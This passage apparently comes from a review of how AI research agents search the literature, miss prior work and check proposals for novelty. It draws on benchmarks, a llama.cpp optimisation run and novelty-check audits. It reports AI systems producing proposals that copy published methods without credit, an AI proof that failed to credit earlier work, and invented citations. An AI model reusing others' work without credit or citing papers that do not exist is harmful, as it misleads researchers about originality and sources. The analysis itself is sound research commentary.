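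The best technique raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor took away the agents' earlier papers but left access to arXiv, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after about ten papers. Three more runs of the sequential design averaged 77.4%, so 78.2% does not seem to have been a fluke. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many attempts on the same test questions.

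The earlier papers also influenced the agents' plans, as the names of the techniques show. For example, one agent followed Meta-Mirror Prompting with Meta-Mirror Prompting 2. Schmidgall and Moor did not count how often plans changed in this way. The agents ran on o3-mini, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and a newer model might depend less on written reports of its earlier attempts.

The sycophancy ablation suggests the same thing, since the agents did worst when they could not see one another's results. One run is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because another agent's recent result, from the same model and benchmarks, applies directly to the next experiment. A published result usually comes from a different model and different data, so the agent has to judge whether it still applies.

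A change of plan may also make no difference to the result. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from ideas written by experienced human researchers with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to implement the human idea before trying anything else, so their early plans were different by design, yet the two groups performed about equally well. Both groups had a literature review, so the comparison tests the value of human proposals, not of reading. But with 60 runs, it is much stronger evidence than the ablation, and it shows that agents that can test many methods may recover from a poor start or abandon a good one. A prior-work check before the first experiment may therefore matter less in a run of 150 experiments than in a project that has room for only one.

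### A run in which the plan and the result both changed

The most detailed account of reading changing an agent's plan comes from SkyPilot's attempt to speed up llama.cpp. The company describes this as reading before experimenting, but the agent based its first four changes on the code alone. It loaded data into the processor earlier, handled more data in each pass of a loop, removed a temporary store and moved a calculation out of a loop. The effects ranged from −2.8% to +0.9%, all within measurement noise.

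Reading papers and competing programs shifted the agent's experiments towards fusion, which combines several operations so that the processor passes over the data once instead of several times. For example, one step in llama.cpp copied a set of numbers, scaled them and added another set, going through memory each time. The agent rewrote the step to do all three in one pass.

Reading also saved the agent some work. A competing version of llama.cpp rearranged data in a way that made it 2.9 times as fast at processing prompts. The agent found that llama.cpp had already adopted this method, so it did not need to build it. Another idea from its reading proved unusable. One paper proposed fusing a whole block of a language model's calculations, but the agent could not make this work with the compressed format in which llama.cpp stored the model.

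The agent ran more than 30 experiments on four rented machines in about three hours, for about $29. It kept five changes, and SkyPilot says ideas from competing code directly informed two of them. In the final comparison, the new version generated text 15% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM processor. It processed prompts 1.2% and 1.9% faster, respectively.

The 15% figure is highly uncertain. On the Intel machine, the original program averaged 41.4 tokens (pieces of words) per second over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The standard error of that average is about 8.6, which is larger than the gain of 6.3 tokens per second. SkyPilot advises trusting only results whose standard deviation is below 2% of the average, but the original program's was 46%. In an earlier test on the same type of processor, the original program reached 48.9 tokens per second with an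 optional feature called flash attention turned off, slightly faster than the improved version's 47.6 with the feature on. One or two unusually slow runs of the original could account for most of the apparent gain.

SkyPilot ran the test itself and included no control in which a second agent continued from the code alone. The agent had identified memory speed as the limit before it read anything, so it might have thought of combining passes over memory, known as fusion, without any help. The clearest case for reading is a fusion that the agent found in the code for graphics chips, but the measured effect of that change by itself was within the noise.

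Other projects that SkyPilot describes show that reading is neither always necessary nor always enough. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran a similar loop without a literature phase on Liquid, the company's software for building web pages from templates. About 120 experiments cut the time needed to process and display a page by 53%. SkyPilot says this worked because the cause of the slowness was visible in Liquid's code. When SkyPilot tried its own agents on PostgreSQL, SQLite and other programs that experts have refined for decades, the gains were too small to distinguish from random variation.

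### Size, direction and certainty

On balance, the evidence suggests that reading helps, especially for newer models. Among the eight older models that Huang and colleagues tested with and without search, search lowered five scores and raised three. The tests of GPT-5.5, PACE and the agents working on sycophancy all used 2026 models, and in each test the agents did better with some access to the literature than with none. Newer models may be better at searching and at ignoring irrelevant papers. But the GPT-5.5 comparison also changed the agent, and the sycophancy comparison relies on single runs, so the trend is tentative.

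PACE's gain of 4.9 points from abstracts is the best estimate of the effect's size, because only access to the literature changed. That gain closes about a sixth of the gap between the score without web access and a full score. It can't be averaged with the gains in the other studies, because a point on a list of planning questions, a point of headroom and a point of accuracy measure different things. It also comes from proof tasks with a fixed goal, and reading might have a larger effect on an agent that chooses its own question.

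A firmer answer would not be very expensive. At about $4 an hour each, five of the agents that Chen and colleagues used would cost about $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the graphics chips that train the models. Ten runs with a literature review and ten without would cost about $19,000, close to what Anthropic spent on its weak-to-strong experiment. Researchers could also compare the agents' opening plans to calculate a plan-change rate, then check whether the runs in which reading changed the plan did better. Deciding whether any particular change was right needs a different kind of test.

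Even that experiment wouldn't test one of the main reasons for a prior-work check, which is to stop an agent from repeating what somebody has already done. All six studies use the literature mainly as a source of ideas, and none measures how many needless experiments an agent avoided. SkyPilot's agent avoided at least one when it found that llama.cpp already had the faster data layout, but that is an anecdote. Huang and colleagues even hid the original paper from the search tool, and Miao and colleagues used a cutoff date to keep the published solution out of the main test. They had good reason, since an agent that finds the answer reveals little about its ability to plan or prove. But their main results therefore can't show how much work an agent would save by finding such a paper, or how often it would find one.

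## Why agents miss relevant work

An agent can avoid repeating published work only if its search finds that work. In most tests from 2026, even the best agents missed about half or more of the relevant papers.

### How much agents find

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven research agents on 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each agent received only a survey's topic and had to find the papers that its expert authors had cited, about 53 per survey.

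A survey tests breadth, but an agent with a specific plan may need only a few papers. *Inspire* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. It rewrote 476 computer science papers as unsolved problems and asked agents for up to ten earlier papers that would help solve each one. The correct answers were the papers the original work had built on. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead took 207 recent papers and asked their lead authors which earlier work had helped them, or could have.

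*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested complete search systems on 1,111 detailed requests, such as one for papers that apply a given method in a given setting. It then gave several models the same search tools and compared them on 100 detailed requests that researchers had checked by hand.

| Test | System | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, the best of the original seven | 20.92% |
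| Zhang and colleagues | Best of three newer agents | 25.14% |
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Best agent on an older model (GPT-4.1) | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Best agent on Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% |
| Pan and colleagues | PaperScout, the best complete system | 35.2% |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol with the shared tools | 64.8% |

The newer agents in the first test gained recall mainly by listing more papers, so a larger share of their lists was irrelevant. Claude Fable 5.1 may have seen most of the test papers during training, which would inflate its score. GPT-5.6-Sol's 64.8% is the strongest result, but it comes from requests that describe what a relevant paper looks like, and an agent with a half-formed idea has less information to search with.

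Recall also varies between runs. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each searched five times for old papers on how a heart protein binds calcium. Given the same instructions each time, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found from 37% to 74% of the papers on an expert's list.

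Some of the misses are harmless. The agent gets no credit for finding a paper that the original authors never used, even though it might have helped just as much. Experts also disagree about what is relevant. When Kim and colleagues asked three coauthors of one paper to pick out the helpful earlier work, the coauthors identified only 43% to 60% of the first author's choices.

### Different words for the same idea

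Most literature searches rely on similarity to the query. A keyword search ranks papers by the words they share with the query. An embedding search converts the query and each abstract into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks papers by how close the lists are. Both can rank a paper low if it approaches the same problem in different terms.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the papers that authors credited were no more similar to the research question than related papers they rejected. About half of the credited papers came from outside the project's subject area, where researchers often use different vocabulary.

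One project, for example, aimed to speed up diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Its research question was about reusing calculations from one step to the next. One helpful paper analysed diffusion models in terms of high and low frequencies. An embedding search on the original question ranked this paper below 100th, but it came up first when an agent searched for "spectral evolution" and "low frequency first". However, the agents found almost none of the other relevant papers that were outside the top 100 for the original question.

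Searches also go wrong when a request excludes something. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol found 81.7% of the relevant papers when requests specified a dataset or experimental setting, but 40.5% when they set boundaries on what to include. One request was for work on remote replication (keeping copies of data at another site) but not local replication. Three search agents found none of the eight correct papers because they treated the excluded topic as a keyword. This matters for novelty checks because many new ideas consist of leaving something out. For example, a search for ways to train a model without warmup will tend to return papers about warmup.

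### Searches that narrow too soon

An agent can search many times, but its later queries often add little. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the first search, which used the research question as written, supplied about two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent ever saw.

One question was about helping agents learn from past experience. Three of the four relevant papers were in the top 30 results for the question itself, but the agent's search tool returned only ten papers at a time. Instead of reading further down that list, the agent searched for the plausibly related topics of meta-learning, transfer learning and analogical reasoning, and those searches found none of the four papers.

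The librarian Aaron Tay found in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that most academic deep research tools ran fixed internal workflows. Such a tool follows the same steps even when the first results suggest that it is searching in the wrong field.

An agent can also get stuck in a citation loop. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes an agent that keeps retrieving and summarising the same papers, which all cite one another. Each new search seems to confirm that the agent has covered the field, when it has covered only one research community's account of it.

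The same paper warns about agents that prefer evidence for their current hypothesis. An agent that expects warmup to help may search for "benefits of warmup" and never see the report that random variation hid the effect. A researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2025 distrusts language models as librarians because the literature is so large that an honest searcher can find support for almost any position.

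*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes monitoring what share of the evidence an agent collects supports its hypothesis. If that share gets too high, or the agent's queries become too similar, the agent must search with new vocabulary, look for contrary evidence and consider analogies from other fields. The proposal is sensible, but the paper does not measure how common these failures are or whether monitoring reduces them.

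### Work that the index doesn't contain

Every search tool covers a limited index of documents. Kim and colleagues searched about 191,000 papers, while the academic search engine Semantic Scholar covers more than 225 million. A larger index contains more of the relevant work, but also more irrelevant papers that can crowd it out. When Pan and colleagues sent each request to Semantic Scholar as a single query, it returned 8% of the relevant papers, while an embedding search of their own database returned 29%. The comparison favours their database, because both it and the lists of correct answers contain only arXiv papers, but it suggests that a single query to a popular search engine is a weak check for prior work.

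An agent may also find a paper it cannot read. In the heart-protein test, 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. When an agent cannot read a paper, it has to judge it from the abstract, which may leave out important details.

Very recent work may not be in any index. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked privately for about a year, say they obtained key results on related equations on August 15. It also reports OpenAI's statement that its agents started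 on September 1 and finished on September 5.

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from this unpublished work, which OpenAI denied. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company later credited both men with concurrent work on one of the related problems. Whatever OpenAI knew, a search of the published record could not have found the two men's unpublished results. Agents are likely to miss concurrent work more often when several groups use similar models on the same problem.

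Other work is public but never becomes a paper. AI safety researchers often post results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or on company research blogs. A failed experiment may be recorded only in a comment in a code repository. An agent that searched only a paper index would have missed the competing programs that helped SkyPilot's agent with llama.cpp.

The four tests in the table count only papers, so they don't measure how well agents find forum posts or code. Kim and colleagues gave one agent access to the web, which changed its recall by at most one percentage point. But they counted a web result only if it matched a paper in their collection, so a forum post describing the right experiment would not have counted.

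### Papers found and then dropped

An agent can leave out a relevant paper even when a search returns it. This may explain much of the poor performance that Kim and colleagues measured. The top 100 results of an embedding search contained 70% of the relevant papers. The GPT-4.1 agent kept only 57% of those in its final top 20, and a deep research agent built on o3 kept only 48%.

However, the agents saw only ten results per search, so they never saw many of the papers in that top 100. The GPT-4.1 agent saw 46% of all relevant papers during its searches, and its final list contained about 40% (57% of 70%). It therefore dropped only about one in eight of the relevant papers it saw. Most of the relevant papers missing from its list had never appeared in its search results.

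An agent can find relevant papers and still leave them out of its final list. For a question about the limits of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, the o3 agent's first search returned two relevant papers, ranked first and fifth. The agent made 21 more tool calls and included neither paper in its final list.

Ding and colleagues also found that most of the loss occurs before the agent chooses papers. They scored each list of papers from 0 to 1, where 1 means the list contains all the labelled papers in the best order. Claude Opus 5 would have scored 0.48 if it had made perfect use of every paper its searches returned. Its choice of papers lowered the maximum possible score to 0.39, and its ordering of them brought the score down to 0.28. For 17.4% of the problems, its searches returned no labelled papers.

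Dropping papers that the search has found matters more when the agent needs one particular paper and the index makes it easy to find. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each describing a single target paper. With short keyword queries, the target appeared in the search results for 88% of the questions, but the agent identified it for only 25%. In 277 cases, the agent had the target in its results, never opened it and gave a wrong answer.

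Poor ranking explains only some of these failures. Even when the target first appeared among the top five results, the agent never opened it in 47% of cases. Limits on text or turns were probably another cause, since 167 of the 277 failures ended at one. Separately, an agent may open the right paper and misjudge it.

### What an empty search proves

A short calculation shows how much an empty search proves. Let p be the probability, before searching, that prior work exists. Let r be the probability that the search finds it if it does exist. The search can come back empty because there is nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p, or because it misses something, which has probability p(1 − r). Adding these gives 1 − pr. The probability that prior work exists after an empty search is therefore:

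p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The table shows the result for several values.

| Probability before searching (p) | r = 25% | r = 65% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 43% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 87% | 76% | 47% |

If there is a 50% chance that prior work exists, and a search has a 25% chance of finding it if it does (r = 25%), an empty search lowers the probability that it exists only to 43%. With r at 90%, the probability falls to 9%.

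The probability that prior work exists, before any search, matters just as much. If several different models readily generate an idea, as happened with one experiment in Kanke's study, other people have probably thought of it too. If that starting probability is 90%, prior work is still about as likely as not to exist after an excellent search tool finds nothing.

Average recall can be a misleading value for r, because an agent trying to avoid duplication only needs to find the closest paper. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 retrieved 21.5% of the relevant papers on average, but found at least one relevant paper for 72.3% of the problems. If p is 50% and a search finds no prior work, the chance that some exists is 44% with r at 21.5%, but 22% with r at 72.3%.

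Neither figure is quite right, because the one paper found may not be the closest to the plan. The closest paper is often easier to find than the average relevant paper because it has the most in common with the plan, but it may be harder to find if it comes from another field and uses different terms.

Li and Zhao's test comes closer to measuring r, the chance that a search finds prior work that exists, because each question had one target paper. If finding the paper means that it appears somewhere in the results, r is 88%, and an empty search lowers the chance that prior work exists from 50% to 11%. If the agent also has to identify the paper, r is 25%, and an empty search lowers that chance only to 43%. The 88% is an overestimate because Li and Zhao had added the full text of the target papers to the index.

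Searching again helps if the second search misses different papers from the first. If two independent searches each have a 25% chance of finding the paper, there is a 44% chance that at least one finds it, and finding nothing in both would lower the probability of prior work from 50% to 36%. Two searches by the same model in the same index will often miss the same papers, so the gain is smaller. A second search is more likely to be independent if it uses a different index or different search terms.

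### Two cases from mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which remain open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from the list. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published.

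GPT-5's search had worked well. The mistake was to treat the word "open" as proof that no solution existed, when it meant only that one person had searched for a solution and found none. An agent that relied on the same label could spend days proving a known result. A literature search before the announcement would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because the model had already done one and someone still needed to ask what its results meant.

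The second case concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts an AI proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee withheld the material while it checked whether the proof was correct and credited earlier work fairly. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that the proof had passed their tests, but that the earlier work it rests on "is not properly credited".

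The committee did not say why. The system may have missed the earlier work, or found it and failed to cite it. It may also have learned the ideas in training and used them without looking anything up. A better search would help in the first case but not necessarily in the others. The committee noted that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. Credit has to be checked separately, because a proof can be correct without naming the people whose ideas it uses.

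### Invented citations

A language model can also produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. An agent checking prior work may then make the opposite error and drop a new idea because of a paper nobody wrote. Invented references also make a search look more thorough than it was. In the heart-protein test, the researchers checked whether the cited papers were real before counting how many were open to readers.

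This is one of the easier failures to prevent. A program can look up each title and identifier and reject those that don't match. A stricter option is to accept only papers that the search tool returned, as Ding and colleagues did. Neither step shows that a real paper supports the claim the agent cites it for.

### What improves a search

Rewording queries has helped in some tests and failed in others. When Li and Zhao told their agent to use short keyword queries instead of the full question, the target appeared for 88% of questions, up from 38%, but correct answers rose only from 18% to 25%. Pan and colleagues also found that short queries were associated with better results. GPT-5.6-Sol's queries averaged three words and turned up 17 new papers each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged five words and turned up seven.

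But Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 expand or rewrite 100 research questions and saw no consistent gain. When the model wrote imaginary abstracts to use as queries, recall roughly halved. The type of search probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Li and Zhao's index matched words, so the extra words in a long question could pull in the wrong papers. Kim and colleagues used an embedding search, which represents the meaning of the whole question.

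A more detailed plan can improve the search too. When Kim and colleagues gave an agent the title and abstract of the finished paper, its recall on the project's central question rose from 39% to 50%. An agent starting a project has no finished abstract, but it can draft a plan and search again with the plan's details.

Agents that search more do not reliably find more relevant work. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol made about twice as many tool calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro and found far more. But in Ding and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 35 calls per problem and found 12% of the relevant papers, while Claude Opus 5 made 21 calls and found 21.5%.

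Forcing the agent to read did not help either. Li and Zhao added a gate that required the agent to try to open a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27% more attempts to open papers, but most of the extra attempts were on the wrong ones. It tried the target paper on only 199 questions, compared with 191 without the gate. The agent correctly answered 60 questions it had got wrong without the gate but missed 60 it had got right, so its accuracy stayed at 24.6%.

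Researchers who want a complete list usually combine several indexes with citation chasing, which means following a paper's references and the later papers that cite it. Pan and colleagues built their answer lists this way, rewording each request ten times, searching Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar, and following citations for up to two steps. Citation chasing can find a paper that uses unfamiliar terms, because another author has already made the connection. But it can lead an agent into a citation loop if every starting paper belongs to the same group.

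The evidence that these methods help agents is indirect. In the same study, PaperScout, which searches repeatedly and follows citations, found 31% of the relevant papers in its top 100, compared with 21% for the best single search. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much following citations or any other single feature contributed.

There is clearer evidence that training helps. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of successful searches on earlier problems. After training, its searches returned no relevant paper for 29% of new problems, down from 56%. Its overall score rose from 0.08 to 0.17, still below Claude Opus 5's 0.28.

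A good search also costs money. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every agent that used Claude Fable 5.1 cost more than a dollar per question and still missed about half the relevant papers. By comparison, one of Kanke's small experiments cost about three dollars.

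## Deciding whether a found paper already covers the plan

Suppose an agent plans to compare several learning-rate warmup lengths on a model with seven billion parameters, and its search returns a paper that made the same comparison on a model with one billion. The agent has to decide whether the paper already covers its plan. If it decides wrongly, it will either repeat existing work or drop a plan that is new.

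Any test of a check has to measure both how often it passes a copy and how often it wrongly rejects a new plan. If the test measured only missed copies, a check could score perfectly by rejecting every plan, and if it measured only false alarms, a check could do so by passing every plan.

### Degrees of overlap

Two pieces of research are rarely identical, so whether a plan is "already done" depends on how much it must differ from earlier work to count as new. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) divide an idea into its purpose, its mechanism (the proposed solution), its evaluation and its area of application. They count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, if it combines these in a new way, or if it applies them to a new area. This standard is generous, since the warmup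 plan could pass just by measuring its results differently.

Experts disagree even when they share a definition and read the same papers. Two experts in that study judged 51 ideas and disagreed about eight, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In four of the eight cases, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and rate the overlap on a five-point scale. A 5 means the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers, a 4 means a large part of it comes from two or three, and a 1 means the work is completely original. The experts gave 18 documents a 4 or 5 and only two a 1. The other 30 had slight or partial overlap with earlier work, and a pass-or-reject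 check would have to treat each of them as either already covered or new.

### The copies that early checks missed

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism because the documents did not credit their sources. They asked each source paper's authors to confirm the case. Confirmed cases made up 24% of the documents, or 36% if cases whose source authors could not be reached are included. *Plagiarism* usually implies intent to copy, but *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses "automated plagiarism" for uncredited reuse that results from how a model generates text, regardless of the researcher's intent.

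One proposal matched a 2023 paper on estimating how far to trust a language model's answers. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and every other part of its method also had a counterpart in the paper. Expert reviewers in an earlier study missed the match, probably because they were rating the proposal's novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

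The experts who did look were told to presume plagiarism, which may have raised their scores. Source-paper authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The study also included no human-written proposals, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote most of the documents, is now very old.

The documents that scored 5 had all passed an automated novelty check. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent evaluation, found the same weakness in Sakana AI's AI Scientist, whose novelty check searches Semantic Scholar. The researchers asked the system for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. It labelled all 12 ideas novel, including two that the researchers had supplied. One of its own ideas was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data.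 One of the supplied ideas, e-fold cross-validation, already had papers under that exact name on Semantic Scholar. The evaluation covered only one topic and one model, GPT-4o, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't give an error rate.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o paraphrase 480 papers into disguised proposals. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when given the source paper and 68.5% when it had to search for it. Much of the difficulty was in finding the source, but the model still missed about one copy in nine when it had the right paper.

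### An audit of both errors

These studies looked for copies that passed a check, but none counted new ideas that a check had wrongly rejected. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) measured both errors for seven existing checks, a baseline modelled on a system called OpenNovelty, and the paper's own check, ClaimNov. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge except ARC, which only compares words.

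The copies came from ICML 2026 spotlight papers, each of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote as four increasingly disguised proposals. The lightest version only changes "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest starts from a different theoretical idea, leaves the method unnamed and has a title that seems unrelated, but it solves the same problem in the same way. This produced 380 usable copies of 95 papers. Each check used one proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, including the source.

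The new ideas came from 30 papers published at another conference, NeurIPS 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 follow-up ideas for each paper. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed each idea's contributions and looked for them in the closest earlier papers and the closest papers from after March 2026. Liu and colleagues kept 400 ideas that had at least one contribution in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. Researchers later carried out at least part of each of these ideas, which is good evidence that the ideas were worth having.

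They also ran the check on the copies again with the source removed from the pool. A copy then counts as new relative to the pool, so if the check still rejects it, the reason must be something other than its overlap with the source.

| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Rejected with source removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' check | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
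| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| OpenNovelty-style baseline | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Chenglei Si and colleagues built the check in the second row for the system that wrote most of Gupta and Pruthi's proposals. It caught every copy, but it also rejected 94% of them when their source paper was missing, so a rejection provides almost no information. The check compares a proposal with its five closest papers and rejects it if any one of them matches, so each comparison adds another chance of a wrong rejection. If the judge wrongly reported a match in 10% of comparisons, and its mistakes were independent, the check would reject 41% of new ideas (1 − 0.9⁵). To reach 96%, the judge would have to be wrong in nearly half of its comparisons,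 so its standard for a match must also be very loose.

In its original system, the same check removed only about 1% of proposals. The AI Scientist's check also became stricter, going from passing all 12 ideas in 2025 to rejecting half of the new ones in the audit. In the audit, both checks used a newer model as judge and a pool of papers chosen to be close to the proposal. Liu and colleagues did not test which of these made the difference. Either way, an error rate applies to a particular combination of check, model and search, and a developer who replaces any of these should measure it again.

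ARC and ScholarEval rejected almost nothing, for different reasons. ARC caught 85 of the 95 most lightly disguised copies, which keep much of the original wording, but none of the others. ScholarEval gives a score instead of a verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to choose the pass mark. With the pass mark that worked best on these data, it would have caught 359 copies but also rejected 29.5% of the new ideas.

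CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did far better than the rest. CoI-Agent rejects an idea only if it is nearly identical to a paper, which explains its low rate of false alarms. The gap between the two could be due to chance, since 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms involved follow-ups to the same paper. ClaimNov's final judgment costs about one cent per proposal, compared with four for CoI-Agent.

### How ClaimNov compares claims

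ClaimNov first has a language model list the proposal's claims, usually two or three. Each claim concerns a problem, a method, a result, or a resource such as a dataset. The model does the same for every paper in the pool. For each claim in the proposal, ClaimNov then retrieves the most similar claims of the same type, normally 10 to 40, with at most one from any paper.

Next, the model rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the proposal's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). ClaimNov converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1, e = (rating − 1)/4, and sorts these from highest to lowest. It then takes an average in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

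coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The novelty of a claim is 1 minus its coverage, and the novelty of a proposal is a weighted average over its claims. The weights are 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources.

One of the disguised papers proposed stabilising reinforcement learning by limiting how much each update changes the model's behaviour. ClaimNov found four claims in the most heavily disguised version. The three best matches for the first claim had ratings of 4, 3 and 3, which convert to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Based on those three alone, the claim's coverage is 0.64 and its novelty is 0.36. Including the weaker matches raises its novelty to 0.39.

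The source paper was rated 4 on three of the four claims. The fourth, about testing the method on both language models and robots, had no close match, and ClaimNov treated it as a problem claim, the type with the most weight. The proposal therefore scored 0.52, about half new, even though it was a copy.

Because a score can mislead in this way, ClaimNov uses a stronger model to judge, from the claims, the matching papers and the ratings, whether any single paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. In this case, the model rejected the proposal and named the source, but it passed the proposal once the source was removed.

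The list of claims matters because most research reuses something. A paper may apply a known method to a new problem or test a known problem with a new dataset, and a judge that reads only abstracts can mistake this partial overlap for a complete one. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge the eight closest abstracts instead of the list of claims, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. But splitting a proposal into claims helps only if the judge considers them together. A rule that rejected a proposal whenever a paper already established its central claim caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the new ideas.

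To test this directly, Liu and colleagues also took 100 of the new ideas and added a contribution from an existing paper to each. ClaimNov passed 91 of these mixed proposals, CoI-Agent 76 and AI Scientist v1 only 18. They then rewrote 62 papers that ICLR, another large conference, had accepted even though a reviewer had said that one of the contributions already existed. ClaimNov rejected 3% of them, CoI-Agent 10% and AI Scientist v1 53%. An agent using the AI Scientist's check would thus have dropped about half of these papers, which were good enough for a selective conference.

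ClaimNov was less good at identifying the borrowed work, ranking the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 mixed proposals. A simple keyword ranking did so for 74. An agent crediting or omitting a borrowed part would do better to use ClaimNov for the verdict and a keyword ranking to find the paper.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) also found that asking a model something specific helped. Model judges rated research questions written by models as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from papers. When the judges were asked to rate how narrow each question was, their ratings agreed closely with the experts' views on which questions were obvious.

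A check that penalises all overlap may also favour worse ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that shared no ideas with any of the 2026 papers. This is only indirect evidence because the comparison is with later papers, not earlier ones, but it suggests that when an idea is unlike anyone else's, it is more often because the idea is weak than because others overlooked it.

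### A hundred proposals

Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, of which 30 copy published work and 70 are new. Thirty is realistic because it falls in the middle of Gupta and Pruthi's range of 24% to 36%, and the rate in mathematics is similar. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. Among contributions that AI systems made without significant human help or known earlier work to build on, about three in ten turned out to have comparable results in the literature. Problem 397, which an AI system proved in January 2026, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

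With the error rates from the audit, four of the checks would sort the 100 proposals as follows.

| Check | Copies stopped (of 30) | New ideas rejected (of 70) | New ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 30 | 36 | 34 |
| Si and colleagues' check | 30 | 67 | 3 |
| CoI-Agent | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ClaimNov | 29 | 1 | 69 |

AI Scientist v1 would reject 66 proposals, including all 30 copies and 36 new ideas. ClaimNov would let one copy through and reject one new idea. If each proposal leads to a three-dollar experiment, running all 30 copies wastes only $90, and an agent with no check would arguably do better than one that discards 36 new ideas to avoid that waste. If each leads to a $10,000 training run, the copies waste $300,000, and a stricter check starts to look reasonable.

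### Why real duplicates are harder to catch

The audit probably overstates how well ClaimNov would work in use. Each pool was a fixed list of papers, and the pools for the copies held about 20 papers, always including the source. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35. A working agent would also have to find the source itself. If its search finds the source 65% of the time, a check that recognises 97% of copies will stop at most 63% of them.

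Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals, which could favour some checks over others. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with two judges from other companies. The list of claims again reduced false alarms, but ClaimNov caught fewer copies, 83% with one judge and 88% with the other.

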